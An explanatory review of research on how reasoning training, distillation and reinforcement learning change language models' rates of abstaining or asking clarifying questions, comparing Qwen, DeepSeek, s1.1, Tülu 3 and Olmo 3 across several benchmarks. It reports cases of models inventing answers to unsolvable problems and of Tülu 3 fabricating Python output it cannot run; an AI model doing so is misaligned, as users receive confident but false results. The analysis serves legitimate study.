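A small dataset can turn an instruct model into a reasoning model, as the s1 models show. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, mostly maths problems, and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They selected 1,000 of these and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Without any special technique at run time, s1-32B solved 50.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The abstention tests used a later version, s1.1-32B, for which the developers replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, according to *Test-Time Scaling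 in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

Muennighoff and colleagues' choice of questions may have affected how s1.1 handles missing information. They discarded questions with formatting faults, including references to nonexistent images, which removed some that were incomplete. For most of the set, they also kept only questions that two Qwen2.5 instruct models had answered wrongly. They did not require the generated solutions to be correct, and an automatic grader judged only 63.0% of R1's correct. s1.1 therefore learned from several hundred examples in which a long trace led to a wrong answer, and probably from very few that ended in a clarifying question.

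DeepSeek used far more data for its own distilled models. Muennighoff and colleagues write that the training set for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was 800 times as large as theirs and that DeepSeek used only SFT. That training set is presumably the one from R1's second supervised stage, including its general examples. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is the parent of R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is more likely a sibling of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, since DeepSeek appears to have started from the Qwen base model.

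QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025, is the only reasoning model in the table that was trained with reinforcement learning on its own reasoning. (It is a different model from the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview.) QwQ-32B too is probably a sibling of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so comparing them has the same problem as comparing V3 with R1.

### Maths problems that cannot be solved

In April 2025, researchers published abstention rates for the Qwen models on four sets of maths problems that can't be solved as written. The first contains 50 computer-generated formulas, each with at least one undefined symbol, such as ((γ)) + Ξ. The second contains 300 elementary-school word problems from SVAMP, whose questions the researchers swapped so that they no longer matched the stories. For the third, they took somewhat harder problems from GSM8K and deleted one of the two or three numerical conditions in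 each. People then removed any that were still solvable, which left 582. For the fourth, the researchers removed a necessary premise by hand from 58 competition problems in MATH 500.

The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it identified the missing premise and then either declined to answer or asked for the information. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge this from the last two paragraphs of each response.

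| Abstention rate on unsolvable problems | Formulas | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.0% | 88.3% | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

QwQ-32B abstained on none of the formulas and on 56.3% of the SVAMP problems.

The GSM8K results are the most informative, because the set is large enough that falls of 19 and 28 points are very unlikely to be due to chance, and because deleting one number resembles what a careless user might do. On complete GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct abstained only 0.5% of the time and the other three models in the table 0.2%. Needless abstention was already so rare that its decline can't account for the falls.

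The formula and MATH 500 results need more caution. On the formulas, the difference between 44% and 42% is a single response. All the MATH 500 percentages are multiples of 1/52, so the researchers apparently scored 52 problems rather than 58, and the gap between 15.4% and 5.8% is five problems. The formula scoring is also debatable, because the researchers told GPT-4o to treat any number or formula with variables as an answer. A model that sensibly left an expression in terms of its unknowns could therefore be marked the same as one that invented values for them. For example, s1.1 gave ((γ)) + Ξ as 63, on the grounds that the two letters stand for 3 and 60 in Greek numerals.

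These published rates combine abstentions that invite the user to supply missing information with abstentions that don't, so none of them measures how often a model asks. In one GSM8K problem, Kyle pays $19.50 for a book and the model has to give the original price without knowing the discount. GPT-4o replied that it couldn't, and offered to do the calculation if the user supplied the discount. Gemini 1.5, given the Greek formula, replied that the symbols needed definitions and gave its final answer as "undefined", without inviting the user to define them.

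The reasoning models often detected that something was wrong. GPT-4o found doubt about missing conditions in 83.3% of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces on the incomplete GSM8K problems, and in more than 95% of those from R1, QwQ and s1.1. The doubt typically appeared within the first few steps, but R1-Distill-Qwen's responses still averaged 2,302 tokens, compared with 519 on complete problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used slightly fewer tokens on incomplete problems than on complete ones (219 against 246).

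The high rates of doubt are hard to compare with the much lower ones that Huang and colleagues found for R1. They looked early in the trace for recognition that clarification was needed, while this study counted a trace as doubtful if any paragraph expressed doubt. Its researchers also found GPT-4o's judgements of doubt unstable and had to repeat them. They report the rates only for incomplete problems. It's therefore unclear how much of the doubt was a response to the missing premise, because a model that habitually questions everything would also score highly.

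### Imitation and reinforcement learning in the Qwen results

The difference in abstention between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct shouldn't be credited entirely to reinforcement learning, because supervised training alone can also lower abstention substantially. On SVAMP, QwQ abstained 42 points less often than the instruct model, and s1.1 abstained 41 points less often after only supervised training on 1,000 examples. On the formulas, where QwQ had the lowest abstention rate of any model, the gaps were 44 points for QwQ and 26 for s1.1. The 18-point difference between them isn't an estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning, because s1.1 is not an earlier stage of QwQ, and QwQ's own supervised examples could have lowered abstention by more or less than s1.1's did.

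Imitation doesn't always have such a large effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on hundreds of times as many examples as s1.1 but abstained more often on every set except MATH 500. The general examples in DeepSeek's data may have preserved some ordinary assistant behaviour. The starting point may also have mattered, since a model trained from the base would have learned its habits from DeepSeek's data rather than Alibaba's. The students' abstention rates also differed from their teacher's. Both abstained more than R1 on the formulas, while s1.1 abstained 27 points less than R1 on SVAMP.

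The training problems could explain much of the fall in abstention for s1.1. The model that Huang and colleagues trained only on complete problems almost never asked for clarification. The training questions for s1.1 were also nearly all complete, so that model may have learned to treat every question as answerable. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short answers to the same 1,000 questions would be a useful control. If abstention fell as far as it did in s1.1, the long reasoning traces would not be the cause.

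The missing-premise study also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas and then tested it on GSM8K. Its responses became much longer, especially on incomplete problems, and it abstained less often. The two checkpoints differ only in SFT, so imitation alone can reduce abstention, even on a different type of problem from those in the training data. But R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so nearly all the examples presumably showed a model answering a question that had no answer. Such examples discourage abstention more directly than traces on complete problems would.

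They suggest that the behaviour began with reinforcement learning that did too little to limit response length, and that distillation then passed it on. The experiment supports only the distillation claim. Weak length limits might explain why a model reasons for thousands of tokens, but a long trace can still end with "this cannot be determined". The incentive hypothesis would more directly explain the missing abstentions. Testing either explanation would require checkpoints from before and after R1's or QwQ's reinforcement learning.

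The results for OpenAI's closed models also make it less convincing that reinforcement learning simply reduces abstention. OpenAI says it used large-scale reinforcement learning for o1, yet o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on all four sets, including 55.7% against 46.9% on GSM8K. The smaller o3-mini, another reasoning model, reached only 23.7% on GSM8K. Outsiders don't know how these models are related or what else OpenAI trained them to do, so the comparison can't isolate a cause, but it does show that a reasoning model doesn't always abstain less than an ordinary chat model.

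### AbstentionBench and its two pairs

*AbstentionBench* covers far more than maths. Its 20 datasets mix questions that a model should answer with questions on which it should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues chose 17 of the datasets from 82 candidates and made the other three by removing the context from questions in existing maths and science tests. Their main score is recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. They also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found that it was generally high.

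They compared two reasoning models with their instruct parents. These are the averages across all datasets:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |

Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop in abstention of 24%, which matches the average of the two drops in percentage points (28 and 20). The relative drops are larger, at about 39% and 30%. Both reasoning models became somewhat more accurate on answerable questions, so the training worked as intended.

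Better inference probably doesn't explain the drops in abstention on the maths sets, where most of the unanswerable questions lack all of their context. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct already answered more than 97% of the complete questions correctly on GSM8K and on UMWP, another set of word problems. R1-Distill-Llama-70B did slightly worse on those questions and abstained much less often on the incomplete ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues judged the reasoning traces along with the final answers, they found more expressions of uncertainty, much as in the missing-premise tests.

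Both reasoning models were distilled, so the falls of 28 and 20 points measure the effect of training on another model's reasoning traces, not of reinforcement learning on the tested model. R1 generated those traces, so its own reinforcement learning may have indirectly affected how the distilled models handle missing information. But the falls could equally come from the choice of questions, the teacher's supervised training or the loss of behavior that Alibaba and Meta had trained into the parent models. *AbstentionBench* also includes checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning in the Tülu 3 family, where average recall fell by only 1 to 2 points.

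The tests differ in how easily a model can notice the missing information. On the *AbstentionBench* version of GSM8K, which removes everything before the final question, o1 abstained on 95% of the incomplete problems with its default settings, compared with 55.7% in the April 2025 tests, which removed only one number. The tests also use different definitions of abstention and different judge models, but a single missing number is surely harder to notice than the absence of everything before the question.

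Few of the datasets closely resemble a conversation in which the user has left something out. Half of the 30 datasets (counting subsets separately) concern underspecified context or intent, but several of these supply a passage or a scientific paper that does not contain the answer, so the natural response is to say so rather than to question the user. MediQ is perhaps the closest to a real clarification problem. It is a set of medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the information about the patient, which a doctor would ask for. Some of the models they tested almost never abstained on these questions, though the multiple-choice format may have made them more likely to pick an answer.

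### Questions in Minecraft dialogues

Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, counted questions directly and reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They used conversations between pairs of people building with coloured blocks in a world like the game Minecraft. The "architect" can see the target structure but can't place blocks, and the "builder" places them without seeing the target. Madge and colleagues selected points in 100 of these conversations where the builder had asked something or an instruction was ambiguous, and had several models respond to the conversation up to each point. They also checked which questions addressed an ambiguous reference to something in the block world, such as "the red end" of a row.

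| Model and prompt | Questions asked | Questions about an ambiguous reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, told to think step by step | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, given a worked example | 327 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

The human builders never asked about these ambiguous references. They usually guessed, placed some blocks and then checked with a question such as "like that?", which risks little when a mistake is easy to undo. Such a check would not count as a clarifying question here.

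Madge and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason tend to ask more questions, and that prompting an older model to reason has a similar effect. However, they class the Llama 3 models as reasoning models, including Llama 3.3 70B, which asked the most questions in their test. *AbstentionBench* uses this instruct model as the non-reasoning parent. The only true reasoning model in their table is DeepSeek-R1 8B, which at that size must be one of the small distilled models rather than R1 itself. It asked more questions than any version of Llama 2 but fewer than Llama 3.3.

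This comparison does not isolate reasoning, because the models range from 3 to 70 billion parameters and differ in generation and assistant training. The two unprompted Llama models at the bottom of the range, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.2 3B, asked almost the same number of questions, while the largest model asked far more, so size or general ability could explain the pattern just as well as reasoning.

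The prompts also encourage the models to ask questions. They require the builder to include a question if the instruction might be unclear, and the response format has a field for one alongside the lists of blocks to add and remove. A model can therefore ask without giving up its turn, and a higher count may mean only that it follows instructions better. In the worked example for Llama 2, an assistant reasons about an ambiguous request and ends with a question, so the rise from 276 to 327 may come from copying the example. The raw counts also include irrelevant questions. For the ambiguous references, where one person judged relevance, the models differ by a handful of questions.

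The Minecraft results are therefore compatible with the falls in abstention. They come from a setting that explicitly invites questions, whereas most of the maths tests only present a problem. R1 asked far more often when Huang and colleagues told it to request missing information. To test whether reasoning training changes the response to such an invitation, researchers could give the builder's prompt to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-70B and count only relevant questions, although this matched pair would measure only the effect of distillation.

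## Qwen3 instruct and thinking versions

Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow two comparisons between reasoning first and replying directly. In the first Qwen3 release, a switch turns reasoning on or off in a single set of weights, so a difference between the two settings doesn't reflect an extra stage of training, although training may have taught the model to behave differently in each mode. For the later release, labelled 2507, Alibaba published separate Instruct and Thinking checkpoints, which makes that pair more like the Qwen2.5-32B models and their reasoning versions. A difference between the 2507 checkpoints can also come from training that only one of them received.

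### How one model came to have two modes

"Qwen3 Technical Report", by Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), describes four stages of post-training for Qwen3-32B and the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The first stage was SFT on long reasoning traces, and the second was reinforcement learning on maths and coding. Over 170 steps of the second stage, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

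The team then taught this reasoning model to reply directly as well, using SFT on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. It calls this stage thinking mode fusion. The team generated the reasoning examples by having the model answer the prompts from the first stage and keeping only acceptable responses. The direct examples came from a curated set that covered coding, maths, translation, question answering, creative writing and role-playing. A flag in the user's message or the system prompt told the model which mode to use, and each direct example had an empty reasoning block before the reply. Developers can therefore turn reasoning off by inserting an empty block.

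The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. In some, the model used tools over complete multi-turn interactions and received feedback from a real environment. For open-ended requests, the team used a reward model trained on human preferences.

Qwen3's direct mode was thus added later to a reasoning model, and turning reasoning off does not restore an earlier checkpoint. Both modes come after the reinforcement learning on maths and coding, and after some agentic reinforcement learning. If that training made Qwen3 less likely to ask clarifying questions, the effect could be equally strong in both modes, in which case comparing them would not reveal it.

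The six smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, acquired both modes by distillation. They first trained on responses that larger models had generated in each mode. Then each small model generated its own responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Like reinforcement learning, this second phase uses the model's own attempts, but it rewards agreement with the teacher whether or not the attempt succeeds. The small models' tendency to ask or not ask for clarification may come from their teachers, so similar results across Qwen3 sizes are not independent evidence.

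Further training can also make the two modes more alike. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that trains a Qwen3 model with thinking off to match the predictions of the same model with thinking on. The model with thinking on also sees a reference solution, but most of the improvement in maths came from transferring thinking-mode behaviour. After such training, a Qwen3 model with thinking off is no longer a clean baseline for a model that doesn't reason.

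### What the switch isolates

With the prompt and settings held constant, switching thinking on and off isolates the effect of reasoning at inference time much better than comparing any pair of checkpoints. That effect varies greatly by task. Qwen reports that its largest Qwen3 model scores 40.1% on AIME 2024 with thinking off and 85.7% with it on. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions, the score is 83.2% with thinking off and 83.4% with it on.

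The settings often differ between modes, though. Qwen used a slightly lower temperature for thinking mode (0.6 against 0.7), let it choose from a wider range of likely tokens, and penalised repeated tokens by default only in direct mode. Anyone who copies these settings changes the randomness of the output as well as the reasoning, and R1's ask rate on one small set of maths problems varied considerably with randomness.

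The flag may also affect how often the model asks clarifying questions for a reason unrelated to reasoning. The model could learn to ask more often when it sees the flag for direct replies if the curated direct examples included some clarifying questions and the reasoning examples, which came from prompts for a maths and coding stage, included almost none. Qwen does not report how many examples of either kind contained questions.

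Turning thinking off may not stop the model from reasoning. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 configurations of models that accept images, including several from the Qwen series, with thinking on and off. They looked for four faults in the visible response, including leaked reasoning such as drafts and self-corrections. Responses with thinking off had at least one fault more often, by as much as 48.64 percentage points. The test was built partly from prompts that had already produced poor direct responses, so ordinary use should show smaller gaps. But the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) from BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, similarly found that models with thinking off often wrote out extremely long chains of possibilities in text-only word puzzles.

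Qwen3 also has a thinking budget, which lets a developer cut the reasoning short after a chosen number of tokens. Varying the budget could test whether more reasoning leads to fewer questions, but the experiment would need a more neutral sentence than the one the standard procedure inserts at the cutoff. That sentence, written in the model's own voice, includes the words "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now", which make the model unlikely to ask the user anything.

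### The separate 2507 checkpoints

Comparing Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 with its Thinking counterpart avoids the problem of leftover modes, but a difference in ask rate has more possible explanations. Separate checkpoints can differ in whether they reason before replying, and also in their training examples, their rewards and the prompt format they expect. Any of these could change the ask rate, as the choice of training examples did when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base. The names show which kind of response each checkpoint gives, but not how much reinforcement learning it had or whether that training included a user who could answer questions.

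BAAI uses the term "non-thinking counterpart" both for a model with thinking turned off and for a separately trained chat model, but its results show that the two kinds of counterpart can behave very differently. It tested models on the New York Times game Connections, in which players sort 16 words into four groups. Turning thinking on raised the original Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy from 28.2% to 55.6%. In the 2507 release, the Instruct checkpoint scored 70.2% and the Thinking checkpoint only 50.8%. The test had just 31 puzzles, but the differences are large and in opposite directions. Someone who used the 2507 pair to measure the effect of reasoning would have concluded that reasoning lowers accuracy.

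### Clarifying questions about code

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often Qwen3 asks for clarification. It used 419 ambiguous tasks, made by deleting one to three necessary details from programming problems. One task, for example, omitted whether a stack of cards could be empty. Each deleted detail had a prepared question that would recover it, along with the answer. The prompt told the model to ask exactly one question if it found an ambiguity and otherwise to return code. GPT-4o judged whether each question matched a prepared one. If it did, the model received the answer; if not, it was told that the point was not ambiguous. The exchange could continue for up to six rounds.

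| Model | Thinking | Questions per task | Solved, ambiguous version | Solved, complete version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Off | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Off | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | On | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |

The tasks called for an average of 1.65 questions, but Qwen3 asked an average of 0.46, so it asked on at most 46% of tasks. Its performance also fell the most when information was deleted. It solved nearly as many complete tasks as DeepSeek-V3.2, but its solve rate on ambiguous tasks was 11 points lower, which suggests that its problem was the missing information more than the programming. The prompt explicitly offered the option to ask, so a lack of permission can't explain Qwen3's low rate.

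Fang and colleagues ran Qwen3 only with thinking off, so their results cover only that half of the comparison. The only model they ran both ways was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. Turning its thinking on reduced its questions from 0.29 to 0.24 per task, about 20 fewer over the whole set. With thinking on, the model also solved slightly more complete tasks and fewer ambiguous ones. This is some evidence that reasoning at the time of use makes a model less likely to ask, but the change is small, and Fang and colleagues also raised the output limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens when thinking was on.

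A model that asks fewer questions may still ask as many useful ones. Fang and colleagues score usefulness with a measure that gives more credit for asking a prepared question early. A useful question in round i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), and the total is divided by the highest possible total for that number of rounds. If two details are missing and the model asks a useless question followed by a useful one, it earns 0.63 out of a possible 1.63, for a score of 0.39. Claude scored 0.12 with thinking on and off, and Qwen3 scored 0.07, the lowest of the models tested. However, because the highest possible total depends on how many rounds the model used, a model that asks one useful question and stops gets a perfect 1, even if two more details are missing. The measure is therefore a poor test of whether thinking makes a model stop asking too soon.

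The question counts cover only the ambiguous tasks, so Claude may have become less inclined to ask questions in general. The models also had no tools, so the results don't show what the Qwen coding agents do when they can inspect a repository.

### Planning a conversation and conducting it

*ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models, with thinking on and off, in conversations that the assistant is supposed to lead. The 328 scenarios cover six areas, including clarifying ambiguous instructions. In the target planning test, the model reads about the user and the situation, then writes a goal for the conversation and the steps towards it. In the dialogue guidance test, it receives a goal and steps and has up to six turns to lead a simulated user through them. GPT-4o played the user and scored both tests from 1 to 10. The temperature was 0 throughout, so sampling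 settings did not differ between the two modes.

Each cell below gives the score with thinking off, followed by the score with it on.

| Model | Planning, all areas | Guidance, all areas | Planning, ambiguous instructions | Guidance, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.05 → 6.51 | 8.50 → 8.38 | 6.23 → 6.47 | 8.84 → 8.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.91 → 6.70 | 8.61 → 8.43 | 6.23 → 7.01 | 9.12 → 8.93 |
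| Qwen3-32B | 6.67 → 6.98 | 8.61 → 8.55 | 6.54 → 7.09 | 8.91 → 8.70 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 6.43 → 6.81 | 8.55 → 8.36 | 6.21 → 6.52 | 8.67 → 8.10 |

Thinking improved planning in all four models and slightly worsened guidance. Guidance fell more than average when instructions were ambiguous, and the largest model had the biggest drop. All four models guided users better with thinking on when the task was to help with a computer problem, so Liu and colleagues' statement that models without thinking gave better guidance in every area is not true of Qwen3.

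Some of these differences may be noise. When Liu and colleagues scored DeepSeek-V3 and R1 three times, they found standard deviations of about 0.26 for planning and 0.15 to 0.21 for guidance. If these measure how much the average score varies between repeats, the overall guidance differences of 0.06 to 0.19 are too small to interpret individually, but if they measure how much the score for a single conversation varies, the averages are far more reliable. The agreement between the four models is weak evidence that the differences are real, because two of the models were distilled from the others.

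To find out why guidance suffered, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the planned steps each message contained. The Qwen and DeepSeek models put more steps into each message with thinking on, and the gap was widest in the opening message. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't, so reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Some thinking models also wrote several turns of the conversation at once or included labels from the plan, such as "sub-target 1". Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning may weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. The largest Qwen3's IFEval score fits poorly with that explanation, because it is nearly the same in both modes.

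A model can score lower on guidance without asking fewer questions. In one scenario, a traveller going to Vietnam wants street food suggestions, and the planned steps are to ask which cities she will visit, whether she has dietary restrictions and what kinds of food she likes. A model that asks all three questions in its first message may tire the user, but its ask rate is the same as if it had asked them one at a time. The plan also tells the model what to ask, so the guidance test can't show whether it would have noticed what was missing and chosen to ask about it. The planning test comes closer to showing this, and the better scores there suggest that reasoning helps Qwen3 work out what needs clarifying, at least when its job is to lead the conversation.

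*ProactiveEval* includes the 2507 Instruct model but not its Thinking counterpart. The Instruct model scored 8.98 for guidance, compared with 8.55 for the original Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking off. Both models reply directly, yet this 0.43-point difference is more than twice the 0.19-point effect of switching thinking on or off in the original. Comparing the 2507 model with the original in thinking mode would therefore show a gap of 0.62 points, most of it unrelated to reasoning.

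### Remembering earlier instructions

BAAI tested both kinds of Qwen3 pair on 63 multi-turn conversations. In some, the user asks for a reminder whenever a certain topic comes up, then brings up that topic later. In others, the user sets rules for a piece of writing or gives a definition that the model must repeat word for word whenever it uses the term. The scores are averages over four runs, and the ranges are standard deviations between runs.

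| Models compared | Type of pair | Replying directly | Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Switch | 87.7 ± 1.5 | 83.7 ± 3.5 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, 2507 | Separate checkpoints | 90.1 ± 0.8 | 87.7 ± 1.5 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Separate checkpoints | 63.1 ± 2.4 | 56.0 ± 4.0 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 and R1-0528 | Separate checkpoints | 89.3 ± 1.5 | 86.5 ± 0.8 | −2.8 |
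| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Switch | 91.7 ± 0.8 | 91.3 ± 2.0 | −0.4 |

The thinking version did worse in every pair, but mostly by small amounts. For the original Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the ranges overlap. For the 2507 pair they nearly touch, and the 2.4-point gap equals about one and a half conversations per run. The ranges reflect only the randomness of the models' output, so a different set of 63 conversations could move the scores further. Qwen reported the opposite result on Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over several turns in eight languages, where the largest model scored 70.2 with thinking off and 71.9 with it on.

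The R1 result is unsurprising because DeepSeek's supervised examples were almost all single exchanges, although BAAI tested a later version of the model. BAAI also read some of the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning traces and found that the models usually tried to recall the earlier instructions but failed to apply them in the reply. BAAI suggests that developers' multi-turn training may not suit models that reason before replying.

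None of these conversations requires a clarifying question, because the user has already given all the instructions. The scores are relevant to what happens after a question, since a model has to remember the user's answer to use it. They don't measure how often a model asks, so a model could score well without ever asking a question.

### Declining to answer factual questions

BAAI's 39 questions about obscure facts come closer to the abstention tests of the Qwen2.5 models, and on these neither kind of Qwen3 pair abstained less with thinking. The original Qwen3-235B-A22B declined to answer 2.6% of the time with thinking off and 3.2% with it on. Both 2507 checkpoints declined 2.6% of the time, or one question out of 39. Rates this low left little room for thinking to reduce them. The models had reason to abstain, since even the better 2507 checkpoint answered 34% of the questions incorrectly.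 The questions weren't missing any details that a user could supply, so the right way to abstain would have been to say "I don't know" rather than ask a clarifying question.

The two releases differ more in their reasoning traces. BAAI used a judge model to find responses where the certainty of the final answer didn't match the reasoning. On the factual questions, it found this mismatch in 83.6% of responses from the original Qwen3 with thinking on, but in only 17.2% from the 2507 Thinking checkpoint. Part of the improvement may come from better knowledge, because the 2507 model also answered more questions correctly (63.5% against 50.6%). On word puzzles, where both models did poorly, the mismatch rate fell only from 93.7% to 84.8%.

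## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, stage by stage

The US-based Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published the training data and the weights after each stage of post-training for two model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Outsiders can compare a model immediately before and after reinforcement learning and read the examples it learned from. DeepSeek did not release the weights from R1's intermediate stages, and Alibaba did not release the base model of Qwen3-32B.

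Researchers have used these checkpoints to study abstention, choices between gambles and power-seeking. Their results show how much a model can change before reinforcement learning starts, though the researchers did not measure ask rates.

### The two training sequences

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, so Ai2's open data covers only the post-training. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released the pretraining text, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The Olmo 3 base models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 developed three branches from them.

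| Model | Stages after the base model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | General assistant |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Short, direct replies and function calls |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR | A long reasoning trace before the answer |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (7B only) | RLVR | Research on reinforcement learning without earlier post-training |

The Instruct and Think branches have the same three stages but different data in each. Think's training examples contain long reasoning traces, and its reinforcement learning covers code and general chat as well as maths. The Instruct examples include many function calls (requests to outside software). The Instruct preference data includes multi-turn conversations, and Ai2 adjusted response lengths to encourage concise replies. Clarifying questions are usually much shorter than full answers, so a preference for brevity could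 make them more common in the Instruct model's replies, provided some of the preferred responses were questions.

Comparing the final Think model with the final Instruct model therefore has the same weakness as comparing the two Qwen3 2507 checkpoints. Within each branch, the DPO checkpoint and the final model are a better pair, because only the RLVR stage separates them. Another useful comparison is between the largest Think model and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which Ai2 produced by extending the earlier model's reinforcement learning.

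RL-Zero, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. It has separate versions for maths, code, instruction following and a general mix. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used checkpoints from individual training steps of the code version, so outsiders can follow its behaviour during training as well as at the end. However, the base model has already learned something about acting as an assistant, because Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in the later part of base training.

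These releases are better suited to studying RLVR than agentic reinforcement learning. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used maths problems and instructions that a program can check, and Olmo 3 added code and chat. None of these tasks resembles a long one in which an agent uses tools and can consult its user.

### Abstention in Tülu 3

Kirichenko and colleagues ran *AbstentionBench* on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and on Tülu 3 after each stage. In most of the six groups of questions, SFT and DPO tended to improve both accuracy and abstention recall. On questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, however, recall dropped sharply at SFT and was lower after post-training than in the base model. RLVR also lowered abstention recall compared with the stage before it.

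Tülu 3's sharp drop in abstention when the context was incomplete came two stages before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training. Someone who compared only the base and final models would see that the final model abstained less, and might well attribute the change to reinforcement learning.

Some of the drop in abstention at SFT may reflect how the judge model scores base models rather than a loss of caution. A base model may continue the text of a question instead of answering it, and the judge could count that as an abstention. SFT teaches the model to answer, which would lower the abstention rate even if the base model had never noticed that anything was missing. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results with 70-billion-parameter models, but those comparisons also start from a base model, so they have the same problem. The comparison between DPO and RLVR avoids it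 because both checkpoints are assistants.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that recall fell at SFT because the data contained few prompts with missing context. The data is open, so others can check this, and it may also explain why results improved on other groups of questions. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Tülu 3's SFT data includes about 11,000 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset that teaches models to push back against users and reject false premises. *AbstentionBench* also takes some of its test questions from CoCoNot. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice on similar questions, which would do little to help a model with an incomplete maths problem.

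The CoCoNot examples also taught Tülu 3 to reject some true claims, which Ai2 did not intend. About 250 of the examples correct a false claim about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model went on to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these corrections, or with added examples that accepted true claims, the models rejected fewer true claims. So a few hundred examples among roughly 940,000 can produce a noticeable habit. A few hundred clarifying questions might likewise teach a model to ask them, and anyone can search the Tülu 3 data to see how many it contains.

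Habits from SFT can also survive reinforcement learning that ought to discourage them. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 65% of the responses use a Python library for symbolic maths. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the library's output, often wrongly. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX, a notation for mathematical text, to the questions, the model did this more often and its accuracy fell. The habit persisted through RLVR on maths, even though wrong answers earned no reward. They found preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can either weaken or strengthen what the model learned in SFT. A habit's presence in the final model is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning created it.

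The fall in abstention between DPO and RLVR is better evidence, since the comparison isolates that stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training with a clear-cut reward for correct answers also affects how the model handles questions without such a reward. This fits the incentive hypothesis, but the judge model makes mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses from other models. Its mistakes would largely cancel out if it made the same ones on both checkpoints, but might not if RLVR changed the style of the responses.

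### Preference tuning and clarifying questions in Mistral 7B

*AbstentionBench* doesn't distinguish questions from other abstentions, but an older study did count clarifications during training. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used 100 online emotional-support conversations. They gave a model each conversation up to one of the supporter's turns and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. A clarification checks what the other person meant, while a follow-up asks for further information. Some follow-ups would count as clarifying questions here, because they seek details that the supporter needs.

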